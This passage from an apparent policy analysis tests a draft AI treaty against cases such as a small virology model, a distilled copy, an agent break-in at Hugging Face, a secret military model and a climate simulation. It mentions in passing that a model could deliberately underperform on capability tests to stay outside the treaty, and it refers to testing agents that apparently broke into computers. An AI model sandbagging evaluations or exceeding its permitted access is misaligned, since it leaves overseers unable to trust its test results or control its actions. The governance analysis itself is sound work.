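Suppose the **very large model** took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Under the combined draft, the outcome depends on why it passed its tests. If testers tried hard to draw out dangerous abilities and found none, the developer should be able to rebut the presumption. If the model has those abilities and reliably refuses to use them, it still "could" help people cause mass death. The developer would then have to rely on clause 4 and keep the model where the developer can stop it. A list or a purpose test would not restrict the model, since nobody is misusing it and selling a chatbot is a permitted purpose.

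A start-up trains a **small biology model** with 5 × 10^21 FLOP, a two-thousandth of the compute threshold, on data about how viruses infect people. The start-up says that it designs vaccines. The capability tests cover the model as long as they include virology.

The AI Act's power to designate models below its threshold probably wouldn't cover a narrow model that predicts mutations. That power extends only to general-purpose models, which the European Commission identifies mainly by training above 10^23 FLOP and an ability to generate language, images or video. The mutation model meets neither criterion. MIRI's draft would also allow it, because the draft requires no approval for training below 10^22 FLOP and encourages specialised research such as drug discovery.

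Under the combined draft, the council could designate the model because it matches a frontier model on the virology test. The start-up would then claim the exemption, and the parties would argue over whether vaccine work needs that particular data. That is at least the right question to argue about, and it would never come up under a compute threshold.

**The distilled copy.** A rival uses 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train a student model on a frontier model's answers, then publishes the student. The Commission's guidelines also treat smaller versions of a general-purpose model as general-purpose models (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025), but this classification brings only the Act's basic duties, such as documentation.

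The combined draft covers the copy if it scores as well as its teacher on one of the tests and the council votes to designate it. By then, thousands of people may have downloaded it. Clause 1 forbids holding a dangerous system, so all of them would be in breach on the day of the vote, and their governments would have to find them.

**The break-in** is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. A compute or capability rule would put duties on OpenAI because of the model it was testing, but the break-in itself wouldn't trigger anything. The harm was far too small to meet the Californian figures, and testing is a permitted purpose. Whether the list covers the break-in is disputed, because it bans people from using AI to break into computers, and it isn't clear that anyone at OpenAI used the agents for that.

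The combined draft covers the incident because of the condition at the end of clause 4. OpenAI took until 20 July to identify its agents, so it would lose the exemption if the model's training took more than 10^25 FLOP, as a frontier model's almost certainly would. This is a severe result for an incident that injured nobody, because OpenAI would be breaking the treaty just by holding the model. Drafters would probably need a lighter consequence for a first failure.

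**The secret military model.** A defence ministry trains a model for analysing intelligence with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The ministry could say that intelligence work protects the country, but clause 4 exempts only declared purposes and it hasn't declared one, so the draft covers the model. It is unclear whether a capability rule would cover the model, because no outsider has tested it.

The model could still be hard to find. Training it on 10,000 H100s at full speed would take about 58 days. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe a satellite-image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below it. That sample is small, and the ministry would probably try to hide the site. Electricity records wouldn't be enough to identify it, because a data centre's steady demand looks much like a cryptocurrency mine's,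 and the United States alone has at least 137 mining sites.

**The simulation.** A climate laboratory runs a model of the atmosphere on 10,000 H100s for 30 days. An H100 performs about 34 trillion operations a second on the 64-bit numbers that such work usually needs, so the run takes about 8.8 × 10^23 operations. In the 16-bit equivalents that MIRI's draft uses, the run takes 3.5 × 10^24 operations, more than three times the draft's limit on training. The AI Act's definition of a floating-point operation is just as broad, since it includes any mathematical operation on floating-point numbers.

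The simulation is still lawful under both texts because they limit training, and a simulation doesn't train anything. But Scher and colleagues list "every supercomputer" among the clusters that states must declare, so the laboratory would have inspectors. To tell AI work from other work, the technical body could restrict the number formats the chips may use. Blocking the short formats common in AI training would do little harm to most simulations.

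A laboratory could also train a weather-forecasting model on its simulations. Aguirre's rule counts the computation used to produce the training data, so a dozen such simulations would bring the total to just over 10^25 FLOP, even if the training itself took very little.

### Where the combination fails

The combined draft does better than any single method in the table, but it also covers more harmless systems. Suppose that the wording of clause 1, the number and the designation power each miss 40 of every 100 dangerous systems and wrongly cover 2 of every 100 harmless ones. If their errors were independent, all three would miss only about 6 dangerous systems in 100, but the draft would also cover nearly 6 harmless ones in 100. There are far more harmless systems, and out of 10,000 of them the draft would wrongly cover about 590, compared with 200 for each method alone.

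The exemption then removes many of these systems, but each holder has to declare a purpose and show that it can stop its system. This could be a lot of work, with no gain in safety, for a university whose small protein model matched a frontier model in one test.

The errors wouldn't be independent anyway, because clauses 2 and 3 use the same tests. A large model could rebut the presumption by deliberately underperforming, and a small one could avoid designation the same way, which would leave both outside the treaty. MIRI's presumption doesn't have this weakness because no test result can overturn it.

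Rebuttal also needs tests that both sides trust. If an American company's model passes, China has to believe that the technical body ran the tests properly and that the company submitted the real model. The treaty must specify what happens if China doubts either. If the presumption stands until every government is satisfied, a rival can block any rebuttal by refusing to trust the results. If a pass from the technical body is enough, a government that doubts the body loses the presumption's protection against the largest models, which it fears most. Agreeing on the tests before anyone knows which models will pass would help.

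When a body has the power to designate what a rule covers, the argument shifts from the rule's text to that body's decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the Union. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that ChatGPT had declared more users than that. It was harder to decide whether a chatbot is a search engine. The Commission decided that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web, and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply.

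A treaty council would face the same kind of question about clause 3, but its members would be voting on one another's companies. On a council of 15, ten votes could designate a Chinese open-weight model but not a similar American one. Giving the United States and China a veto would prevent that, but then neither country's models could be designated without its consent. The council could publish its reasons and test results for each decision, which would make bias easier to see.

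The review date has its own risk. If the parties miss the first review, clause 5 lowers the number from 10^25 to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Many existing models are above that, including published ones whose copies nobody could stop. After a second missed review, the number would be about 1.2 × 10^23. The European Commission gives 10^23 as typical for a model with one billion parameters, which can run on an ordinary laptop. A default this strict would get governments with large AI companies to negotiate, but a government without any might prefer to let the review fail.
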